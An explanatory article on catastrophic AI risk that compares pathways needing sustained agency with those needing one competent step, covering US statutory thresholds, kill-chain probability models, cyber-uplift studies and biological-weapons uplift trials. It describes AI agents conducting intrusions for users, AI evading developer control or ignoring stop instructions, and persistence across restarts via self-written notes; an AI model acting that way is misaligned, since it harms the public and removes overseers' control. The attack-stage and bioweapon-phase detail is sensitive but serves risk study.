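# Catastrophic AI risk: which pathways need sustained agency and which need one competent step

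## What does it mean for a catastrophe to need sustained agency?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that an AI system causes, or helps someone to cause, death or destruction on a very large scale. Researchers and lawmakers usually sort the routes to catastrophe by subject, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, damage to infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. The routes also differ in how long a person or AI system has to keep working at them. Some take months of effort towards one goal, while others need only one competent step because everything else is already in place.

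A December 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid, carried out without AI, involved both kinds of work. The intruders appear to have entered the power companies' networks more than six months before the blackout, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. On the day of the blackout, they struck three companies within half an hour of each other and cut off about 225,000 customers. They did this by using the companies' own control screens to open circuit breakers, each of which opens in well under a second.

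The months of preparation are an example of sustained agency, which is goal-directed action over many dependent steps, adjusted to feedback and setbacks. Steps are dependent when a later one can go ahead only if the earlier ones worked. The philosopher Michael Bratman pointed out in the 1980s that an intention, unlike a passing wish, persists until its holder finds a reason to reconsider it, and that it leads to further intentions about how to carry it out. Someone who intends to cause a blackout in December has to find a way into the network by spring, and look for another if the first one closes.

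The command to the breakers is a single competent step, meaning one output or action, produced in one short episode, that causes the harm or makes it possible given what is already in place. Here that was six months of work, without which nobody could have sent the command. In other cases, other people do the groundwork, or it comes from the way engineers built a system years earlier. A pathway is the whole sequence of events leading from the use or behaviour of an AI system to a catastrophe, and it can contain both long stretches of sustained agency and single steps that the outcome depends on.

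### How much harm counts as a catastrophe

Two recent US state laws provide a floor. The first is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. It applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that a developer trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

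- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same floor and list. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

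No item on the list has a set duration. Expert help with a weapon could be one answer or a year of tutoring, and a cyberattack without oversight could last a minute or a month. Neither statute sets a minimum duration even for evading control, which sounds like it would require a persistent system.

The threshold of 50 people is a drafting choice. An earlier draft of SB 53 set it at more than 100, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The version of RAISE that Hochul first signed, in December 2025, set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 or more people or at least $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the final figure as more than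 50. Moving the threshold from 100 to 50 probably does little to change which pathways matter or how long they take.

The words "single incident" have more effect. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a proposal for common danger thresholds across AI companies, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out that SB 53 counts property damage from one incident, not a yearly total. They cite an estimate of about $500 billion a year for cybercrime damage worldwide, with a wide margin of error. Damage on that scale could include no catastrophe under the statute if it came from many small frauds. New York's legislators also explicitly excluded falls in the value of a company's shares from damage. The 2015 blackout almost certainly falls below the statutory threshold too, since it lasted only hours and SANS and E-ISAC rated its effect on the power system as low.

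Both laws exclude the risk from information a model gives if much the same information is publicly available from a source other than an AI model. The reasoning is similar to that behind "uplift", the increase in a person's chance of success from AI help compared with the tools they already had.

Some authors use "catastrophe" to mean something far larger. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, for instance, it is the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity. A pathway that could kill 51 people may fall far short of causing that, and the two outcomes may require very different amounts of persistence.

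### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses an AI to cause. Anterola and colleagues use the word in nearly the same way, for risks in which an AI system helps a human cause harm. Misalignment is harm from an AI pursuing something that neither its developers nor its users wanted.

In misuse, a person has the harmful goal and can keep the project going between uses of the AI. In misalignment, no human wants the outcome, so if the pathway needs someone to keep steering towards the harm, the AI has to do it, though people may help unknowingly by continuing to run the system. Plain mistakes are neither misuse nor misalignment. For example, a model that misreads a dosage table can cause a patient's death even though neither the model nor anyone using it had a harmful aim.

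Loss of control means AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Both statutes list loss of control that causes death or bodily injury among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report, but neither defines the term. If an AI agent ignores an instruction to stop and an engineer shuts it down ten minutes later, that is a lesser failure, because the engineer has regained control. The term describes an outcome, whatever the motive. A misaligned AI might cause it, and so might a person who deliberately sets a system running where nobody can switch it off.

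### Episodes and short-sightedness

An episode is one bounded run of an AI system, and nothing that happens after it ends counts towards the system's training objective. In training by reward, developers score what the system does during an episode and adjust the system towards whatever scored well. An episode can be any length, whether it is one short reply or a task that takes several days.

"Myopic", or short-sighted, can describe either how an AI is trained or how it thinks. Myopic training rewards only the immediate step or the current episode. An AI with myopic cognition cares only about near-term outcomes. In the extreme case, it considers only how best to answer the current question. Myopic training may not produce myopic cognition, just as paying workers by the day doesn't make them care only about today. Whether it does depends on the particular training method.

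A myopic system can also be highly skilled. It could find a flaw in a program as well as a far-sighted system could, provided the work fits inside the episode. If the episode lasts for days, the system could take hundreds of steps, each depending on earlier ones, without giving any weight to what happens the week after. A developer who wants to limit persistence can therefore separately adjust how far ahead the system's goals extend and how long it runs.

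### Four measures of length

When someone describes a pathway as long, they may have any of four quantities in mind.

The number of **dependent steps** is how many actions have to succeed in order, each building on the one before. Trying a hundred keys in a lock is not a hundred dependent steps, because one key can fail without affecting the next attempt.

**Skilled working time** is the number of hours that competent people would need to do the work. Researchers use the same unit for an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. An AI with a ten-hour time horizon may take only twenty minutes to finish a task that would take a skilled person ten hours.

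**Calendar time** is the time from the first act to the harm, including all time spent waiting for things like a delivery, a job offer or a night when the guard is away.

Between steps, the AI, a person or an organisation may hold the goal. Armies and companies can pursue an aim for years while their members come and go. There may also be nobody holding the goal, when a physical or automated process runs by itself, as a fire does when it spreads whether or not anyone still wants it to.

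The last measure needs care when applied to AI systems that work in a series of short runs. Suppose a program restarts a model every hour and gives it the notes from the hour before, and the goal persists in those notes. If a person reads the notes and decides what to do next, that person holds the goal, but if the model writes the notes itself and the program restarts it without anyone checking them, the AI system as a whole holds it.

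The measures can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A town lies below a dam and might flood in three ways.

In the first case, a man with a grudge takes a job at the dam and waits two years until he has a night shift to himself. He then asks an AI system one question about the gate controls and opens the gates.

In the second, a woman instructs an AI agent to break into the dam's computers and open the gates, then goes to bed. Overnight, the agent does work that would have taken a skilled intruder five weeks.

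In the third, an AI system sorts inspection reports and files a warning about a blocked drain under "resolved". Water collects behind the wall for eight months until the wall gives way.

| Route to the flood | Dependent steps | Skilled working time | Calendar time | Who holds the goal between steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employee | 4 | About an hour, apart from his ordinary shifts | Two years | A person |
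| The overnight agent | About 300 | Five weeks | Six hours | The AI |
| The misfiled warning | 1 | A minute | Eight months | Nobody |

The employee's route takes the most calendar time but needs only one answer from the AI. The agent's route takes the least calendar time but the most steps and working time. It is still misuse because a person chose the goal, even though she was asleep while the agent pursued it. A ban on running AI agents for more than an hour would have stopped the overnight agent, unless the woman had got up every hour to restart it, but would have made no difference to the other two floods.

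The same four questions apply to biological weapons, network intrusions, attacks on infrastructure, single triggering actions and loss of control, and the answers can again differ from one question to another.

### Why it matters who supplies the persistence

Limiting an AI's persistence is a strong safeguard against a catastrophe that needs the AI to keep pursuing a goal. Developers can keep episodes short, withhold memory between them and reward only near-term results, so that a harmful project would stop at the end of each run. These limits protect much less if a person can supply the persistence by keeping the notes, coming back the next day with the next question, and trying something else when an answer turns out wrong. The AI may then need to help only with a bottleneck step, one so hard or expensive that making it easier affects the pathway's success more than easing any other step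 would. The limits would also make AI less useful for long software or research projects, so it is worth knowing how much danger they would remove.

People disagree about whether those who want to cause a catastrophe are held back more by a lack of persistence or a lack of skill. Some think persistence is scarce. In their view, many people have wished for mass destruction but few have come close because it takes long, dull, organised work, during which money runs out, accomplices quarrel and the police take notice. An AI that never gave up would remove an obstacle that has protected everyone so far, and where no human wants the harm, only the AI could carry a plan forward. Others think that states, criminal groups and a few obsessive individuals have always had enough persistence, as the people behind the 2015 blackout did without any help from AI. On this view, such people often lack skill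 at one or two hard steps, which a model can provide by answering one question well, even if it then forgets the conversation. Failed plots do not easily settle the disagreement, because a lack of either skill or persistence can result in an unfinished weapon.

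## How is a path to catastrophe split into steps, and where does AI help enter?

Security analysts were dividing attacks into steps long before AI became a concern. In 2011 the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin published the "kill chain", which splits a network intrusion into seven stages. The attacker has to get through every stage, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the intruders spent months getting through roughly the first six stages, and the seventh was opening the circuit breakers.

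MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a more detailed catalogue called ATT&CK. It sorts the behaviour of real attackers into fourteen "tactics", such as getting into a network, stealing passwords and moving from one machine to another. Researchers now use both schemes to work out which parts of an attack an AI model could make easier, and some have drawn up similar chains for biological weapons.

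### How the probabilities combine

Suppose a pathway has k steps. Let p₁ be the probability that the first step succeeds, p₂ the probability that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on. The probability that the whole chain succeeds is the product:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

The formula is exact when each probability is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps did. If the probabilities are instead each step's average success rate taken alone, it holds only when the steps are independent.

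Sometimes there are two ways to complete a step, with probabilities p and q. If the attacker can try both and their outcomes are independent, the step succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). A burglar with a 40% chance of picking the lock and a 30% chance of finding an open window gets in 58% of the time. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate "choice" rule for attackers who have to commit to one route because trying both would expose them.

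Retrying a step can be treated as taking another route with the same chance of success. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the step succeeds within n tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies these formulas to an invented chain of ten steps.

| Ten-step chain | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Every step at 0.9 | 0.9¹⁰ | 35% |
| The same, restarting from the beginning once after a failure | 1 − (1 − 0.35)² | 58% |
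| The same, with one retry at each step | 0.99¹⁰ | 90% |
| Nine steps at 0.9 and one at 0.1 | 0.9⁹ × 0.1 | 4% |
| The same, with the nine easy steps made perfect | 1⁹ × 0.1 | 10% |
| The same, with only the hard step raised to 0.5 | 0.9⁹ × 0.5 | 19% |

A chain of ten steps that each work nine times in ten fails about two times in three. Retrying each failed step once cuts the failure rate to about one in ten. Restarting the whole chain helps much less, because the attacker has to repeat the steps that had already worked. Persistence matters largely because a persistent person or AI system notices that a step has failed, keeps the progress already made, and tries again. The gain is larger when the steps are less reliable. If each of the ten steps works only half the time, the chain succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, but allowing up to seven tries at each step raises the success rate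 to 92%.

Raising the hard step's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the chance of completing the whole chain by five, whatever the other nine probabilities are. Raising an easy step from 0.9 to 0.99 increases it by only a tenth. An AI that did all nine easy steps perfectly would therefore help this attacker less than one that could only give decent advice on the hard step. Testing whether a model can run a whole chain by itself would miss this help with the hard step.

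Repeated tries can also make up for a lack of skill. Seven tries at a step with a 0.1 chance give a 52% chance of at least one success, slightly better than a single try with the AI's help. But this assumes that every try is a fresh chance. When that isn't true, one good answer helps far more than repeated tries. Someone who misunderstands how a machine works will probably fail the same way the seventh time, and an intruder who sets off an alarm may not get a second try.

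### From probability to expected harm

Risk modellers go on to multiply the chance of success by how often people try and how much damage each success does:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

Anterola and colleagues, who use this formula in their proposal for common danger thresholds, give illustrative figures for a world without AI. They assume 80 million phishing attempts a year to steal account credentials, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, for a total of $80 billion in expected harm a year. For compromising systems on a national scale, they assume 12 attempts a year, the same success rate and $10 billion of harm per success, for a total of $12 billion.

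The phishing total is larger, but only the national-scale attacks are individually large enough to count as catastrophes. Expected harm is a reasonable guide to the total damage AI might add, but it is much less useful for assessing catastrophes unless large events are listed separately.

AI can raise any of the three terms by bringing in more attackers or letting each try more often, by making a step more likely to work, or by increasing the damage at the end. Sending a million fraudulent messages, for example, increases the number of attempts without requiring anyone to pursue a plan for long.

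### Which steps cost attackers most

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for the hard steps in real attacks. They started with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, and Google's records of past breaches. From these they chose seven types of attack that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI, including phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a website with traffic) and zero-day attacks, which use a software flaw the defenders don't yet know about.

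They then asked ten offensive-security experts at Google, whose work is to think like attackers, to estimate the cost of thirteen major attacks since 2010, including the one that caused the 2015 Ukrainian blackout. Each expert took two cases and estimated the working days and money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI tools. A second expert then reviewed or commented on every case. The researchers priced the working days at a salary of $500,000 a year and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

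| Stage of the kill chain | What the attacker does | Bottleneck in how many of 13 cases | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponization | Prepares the malicious software or message | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to make it run | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3% |
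| Command and control | Sets up contact with the foothold | 3 | 6% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, encrypts or disrupts | 5 | 18% |

More than half the cost comes before anything malicious reaches the target, though the experts found the cost more evenly spread in the major data breaches. The sample is only thirteen cases, so a single one can distort the averages. Including the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign raises the average cost of the final stage from $16,500 to $525,000.

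A stage's cost is also different from its chance of failure. An expensive stage can be almost certain to work, in which case it barely lowers the product of the probabilities, while a cheap stage that is likely to fail lowers it a lot. Rodriguez and colleagues fear a collapse in costs. Finding an unknown flaw can take an expert months, which has limited some attacks to well-funded groups. If AI did that work cheaply, people who could never have paid for the attack could attempt it.

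To see whether AI was close to doing this, the team gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from early 2025, fifty challenges that tested skills needed at the bottlenecks. It solved eleven, including one of the twelve hard ones. It did best at avoiding detection, succeeding in 40% of attempts, and worst at exploiting vulnerabilities, succeeding in about 6%. It often made small errors in its commands or got stuck trying minor variations of something that had already failed. The retry formula would overestimate such a system's chance of success, because its later attempts were hardly independent of its first. Models released a year later do far better, so the score is out of date, but the method is still useful.

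### Models that put a number on each step

The DeepMind framework can show where AI might save an attacker effort, but it does not estimate harm. Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, describe a method for estimating it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling (2026)*, a workshop paper, lists their work among the few publications that the field now builds on.

The modellers first describe a scenario and estimate its risk without AI, using incident records and expert review. They then pick a test that AI developers already use and ask experts, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to complete a given step if it had an AI that could solve the test's tasks up to a certain difficulty and nothing harder. The experts give a best guess and a range, discuss their answers, and revise them. A computer simulation then repeatedly draws values from these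 ranges to produce a spread of possible yearly damage.

To check its reviewers, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one cybersecurity expert. He disputed all three, which shows that he was reading carefully but not that the other nine were right.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025, often cited as Barrett and colleagues), Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They started from DeepMind's attack types but extended them, because some, such as phishing, are only one step of an attack. For each scenario, they kept only the MITRE tactics whose failure would make the whole attack fail, and multiplied the probabilities.

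In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the expected harm. They helped most with three tactics: getting in, running malicious code, and doing the final damage. No single factor consistently explained most of the increase, whether the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success, or the damage per attack, so AI seemed to increase both the quantity and the quality of attacks.

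These results are tentative. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. For the others, the team used language models to simulate experts. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts gave probabilities similar to the humans' but often much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attacks. The paper recommends against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

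### Why one method gives 0.084 and another 0.60

Anterola and colleagues used the same approach to ask when AI companies should have to add safeguards. For cyberattacks, they propose a shared trigger for all companies, which is met when a model's rate of completing an entire simulated intrusion on a fixed computing budget is reliably above zero. For biological weapons, they conclude that nobody can yet defend a numerical trigger, because no independently checked test covers the whole chain and there are almost no past attacks to compare with. For automated AI research, they would require safeguards if a model made progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for three months or more.

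Their central cyber estimate is that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $68 billion of harm a year. About 73% of this would come from phishing, fraud and other common attacks. They stress that most of the inputs are their own assumptions.

One input is the chance that an attacker using such a model takes over a large company's network. They estimated it in two ways. Multiplying the probabilities of the phases gives

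0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.084

The UK's AI Security Institute had also tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and the model completed six of ten runs, a success rate of 0.60. That is about seven times the other figure, 0.084, though both are meant to describe the same thing. Anterola and colleagues used 0.60 in their harm estimate and left the gap as an open question. Using 0.084 instead would lower their estimate of the harm from attacks on large companies from $18 billion a year to about $2.5 billion.

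Luck is unlikely to account for it. Six successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, which is a wide range but well above 8.4%. (An earlier evaluation of the same model found only three completions in ten, which would leave more room for chance.)

The guessed inputs are a more likely cause. The seven probabilities come from the ransomware scenario for small businesses, and Anterola and colleagues applied them to a takeover of a large network. If the probabilities are for attackers working without AI, the two figures measure different things. Varying the probabilities for the two phases that were hardest for the models in the test moves the product only between about 0.05 and 0.12, so the probabilities for other phases would have to be wrong too. The paper's baseline table gives another figure, a 50% success rate for ransomware attacks on large companies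 without AI, which the researchers chose so that all their pathways would add up to $500 billion.

Retries could close the gap between the product of the seven figures, 0.084, and the observed 0.60 without any change to the figures themselves. If each figure is the chance of success on a single try, one retry at each phase raises the product to 0.47, and two retries raise it to 0.75. Models also complete more of the simulated attack when they have a larger computing budget, as one would expect if they use the extra computing for more tries. However, the experts were estimating success at each tactic over a whole attack, so their figures may already include some retries.

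Conditions in the test may also be easier. Every model starts from the same fixed entry point, and if that makes the first phase certain, the product rises to 0.14. A test without active defenders would also make persistence look more useful than it is, because an AI could fail noisily twenty times and succeed on the twenty-first, whereas a real company might have shut it out after the second failure.

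Finally, success at one step may be correlated with success at the others. If half of all attackers are skilled enough to complete all seven phases of an intrusion and the other half fail at every phase, the average success rate at each phase is 0.5. Multiplying the seven averages gives less than 1%, even though half of the attackers succeed. A model that is good enough for one phase is probably good at the next, so multiplying averages would underestimate its chances.

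Several of these causes could combine, though either retries or poor inputs alone could explain most of the gap. Researchers could help separate the causes by recording how many tries the model needed at each phase and by repeating the test against people defending the network.

### Routes that nobody listed

Modellers accept that a chain covers only the routes somebody thought to write down. Murray and colleagues point out that splitting a step into finer parts inevitably leaves out some ways of completing it, which an expert estimating the whole step might have allowed for. Experts may also each picture a different attack, so that their combined estimates don't describe any attack that someone could carry out. Murray and colleagues' remedy is to stop splitting a step when there is already good data on how often the whole step succeeds.

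The standard way to allow for unlisted routes is a "leak" term, an extra probability that the harm happens in some way outside the model. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. This may cause little error for common crimes with a long record, but for rare events the leak term could matter more than everything in the model. If the listed routes have a one in 1,000 chance of success and the unlisted ones a one in 100 chance, the model's estimate is too low by a factor of about eleven.

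They justify their choice of familiar scenarios by arguing that new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. They wrote that in December 2025, so those twelve months are nearly over. The claim was also about cyberattacks, for which past attacks offer some guidance. Catastrophes that no human intends have almost no precedents, and the paper notes that loss of control has no non-AI baseline. The authors also expect their method to underestimate risk when a few extreme events cause most of the harm, and recommend modelling those events separately.

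They say that each step's probability already assumes the earlier steps succeeded, and that a modeller can add shared causes, such as an attacker's skill, that affect several steps. They didn't model every link because the calculations would have become too heavy. The remaining errors can go in either direction. Ignoring the link between an attacker's skill at one step and the next makes a chain look less likely to succeed than it is, while treating alternative routes as independent makes success look too likely, since one alert security team may block them all.

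Their broader defence is that experts can use published numbers, even poor ones, to find exactly where they disagree. That is fair, and comparing steps requires less precision than estimating totals. Raising the probability of a necessary step from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the result by five even if every other number is wrong. But this holds only if the step really is necessary. If an unlisted way around it works half the time, the attacker's chance of getting past that point is 55% without the AI's help and 75% with it, an increase of about a third.

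## How long does a biological weapon take to make, and what does AI shorten?

The few biological weapons programmes with a public history took years or decades, and most achieved less than their backers wanted. Each had to go through four broad phases. People first decide what they want to do and plan how to do it. They then acquire materials, equipment and a place to work, produce the weapon, and deliver it to a target. An AI can do much of the planning in minutes, because planning is largely reading and writing. The other phases require people to handle physical things, which takes up most of the calendar time.

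Living material takes time to grow, so a laboratory worker may wait days or weeks to learn whether an experiment worked. If it failed, somebody has to find out why and start again. Much of this waiting remains even when machines do most of the work. In one harmless project, the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to find a cheaper way of making a common test protein. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, reports that the model helped to design more than 36,000 experiments and that the cost fell by 40%, but the project still took six rounds and six months. People chose the goal, set the limits and improved some of the materials.

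### Aum Shinrikyo and the Soviet programme

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese doomsday cult with about 10,000 members in Japan, several trained scientists, and assets that outsiders put at hundreds of millions of dollars. Between about 1990 and 1995, its members tried about ten times to attack people with biological agents and, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody. Frustrated by these failures, they turned to chemical weapons, according to OODA Loop's *Technical Hurdles Separate Terrorists From Biowarfare*. In March 1995, after about two years of chemical work, they released the nerve gas sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines. The attack killed 13 people and injured thousands, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). That toll probably meets the casualty threshold in the Californian and New York laws.

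The cult's members carried on through years of failure, but some of the attempts they repeated could not have worked, and they didn't know it. The retry formula doesn't fit those attempts because it assumes that each try has a fresh chance of success.

Several people who work on biological risk named Aum to The Irish Times as an example of the kind of group that AI might help. But Aum's deadly attack was chemical, and its biological weapons work failed even though the group was rich and patient and included scientists. Whether a good adviser would have changed that depends on how much of the failure came from ignorance that a sentence of advice could have corrected, and how much came from a lack of practised skill.

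The Soviet Union began military work on biology in the late 1920s and greatly expanded it in the early 1970s, soon after signing the treaty that bans biological weapons. President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of its main organisation who moved to the United States that year, recalled that about 60,000 people worked on it at its peak and that it cost close to a billion dollars a year. These are his own estimates, and other accounts differ.

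Unlike the cult, the Soviet state did produce weapons, and in large quantities. Its best-known death toll came from an accident in 1979, when a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax into the air and killed at least 66 people. The release was brief, but it could happen only because the state had spent years building and staffing the plant.

In a 2012 journal article, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributed the success or failure of bioweapons programmes largely to how people organise and manage the work, and to the social setting in which they do it. She found the same constraints in small programmes, such as South Africa's and Aum Shinrikyo's, as in large ones. For a later book of the same title, she interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and concluded that developing bioweapons is difficult, slow and expensive, and rarely gives the expected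 results, however much is spent.

Her cases may make the task look harder than it is today. Most of the work took place before the mid-1990s, when laboratory equipment and commercial services were much worse. The record would also omit any programme that has stayed secret, whether it succeeded or failed.

### Skill that people cannot get from reading

Part of Ouagrham-Gormley's explanation is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully pass on in writing. The sociologist Harry Collins found a classic example in the 1970s when he studied British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded from published articles alone, and the laboratories that did succeed had been in contact with people who had already built one.

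Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* describes the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate biological procedures require, which people usually acquire from a mentor at the bench. Ouagrham-Gormley adds that secrecy restricts how knowledge spreads. A group in hiding cannot easily ask an outsider what it is doing wrong, and its leaders may not want members to discuss their work with each other.

A group trying to make a biological weapon can get advice from an AI model without recruiting an expert, although the company that runs the model may be monitoring its use. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. Video, for example, can show a hand movement that text can only describe. It is unclear how much more of this skill AI can pass on.

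### The largest laboratory trial so far

For several years, researchers tested AI's effect on this work mainly through written exercises. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies that include two laboratory trials from 2025, which had only eight and ten participants.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

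Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus used in gene therapy. The researchers gave them a goal for each task, a fully equipped laboratory, and an inventory that included irrelevant materials, but no instructions. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

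The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only four people in the AI group and five in the other group did. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The forecasts were far too high for both groups, as were the researchers' own assumptions.

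| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks: researchers' assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks: forecasters' prediction | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks: actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells: actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells: those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Among all 153 participants, the differences between the groups were small enough to be chance, though the difference in growing cells came close to statistical significance. That difference was significant among those who attended regularly. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The main result is therefore weak evidence on whether AI gives a moderate advantage.

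Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit). The estimated probability of any benefit was about 85%. The gain for a chain of three tasks can't reliably be calculated by cubing 1.42, which would give almost threefold, because the tasks were linked and AI helped more with some than with others. In the same analysis, the direct estimate for the three core tasks was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

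AI's clearest benefit was speed at the easier stages. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner than the internet group. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got through. People who get further may be more likely to succeed eventually, but eight weeks was too short to find out.

The trial covered only part of the production phase. Participants did not have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one continuous project, and some tasks were simpler than the real work. But they could not study between sessions or ask anyone for help, both of which a determined person might do.

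Much of the participants' persistence also came from the trial itself, because researchers scheduled the sessions and paid by the hour. Even so, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions. Someone working alone and in secret would have to keep going without a schedule or wages.

### Why written tests and laboratory results differ

AI's help looks much larger when the task is to write a plan. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, non-experts wrote plans for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used AI as for those who used only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds rise faster than probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, 54% of the AI group would have done so.

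The institute also found that human experts scored 44% on troubleshooting questions and that the best systems scored almost 90% higher than the experts. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Most participants in the Hong trial failed even though they could use o3.

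One reason may be that experts write the test questions, choosing the relevant details and describing them in technical terms. A novice may not know which details matter or notice when the answer is wrong. Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

Real laboratory evidence is also messier than most test material. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) points out that everyday work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Tests that use images from scientific papers may miss this, because authors choose their clearest pictures.

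Some of the failures in the trial had little to do with manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, with colleagues at the research organisations SecureBio and RAND) re-examines the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the task of assembling DNA. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 of the 60 people who requested materials asked for the right ones, but many of the 56 had also asked for wrong items, and some then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 29 people used an approach that could have worked. The models had often given incorrect advice. Clumsy laboratory work had looked like the main obstacle because 56 people asked for the right materials and only 12 completed the task.

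These counts form a chain like those in the previous section:

60/77 × 29/60 × 12/29 = 12/77 ≈ 16%

If better advice had led all 60 people to a workable approach, and the same 41% had then succeeded in the lab, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who found a workable approach may also have been better at lab work. Even so, the low success rate is weaker evidence that tacit knowledge is a barrier than it first appeared.

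The SecureBio and RAND team reports that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. The team expects future trials to find more uplift, but no published laboratory trial appears to have tested this with novices using 2026 models.

The UK AI Security Institute reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Its report gives no success rates for these studies and no results for a comparison group. The link between use and success may also arise because people whose experiments are going well have more reason to keep asking the AI questions. Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier use and success at growing cells.

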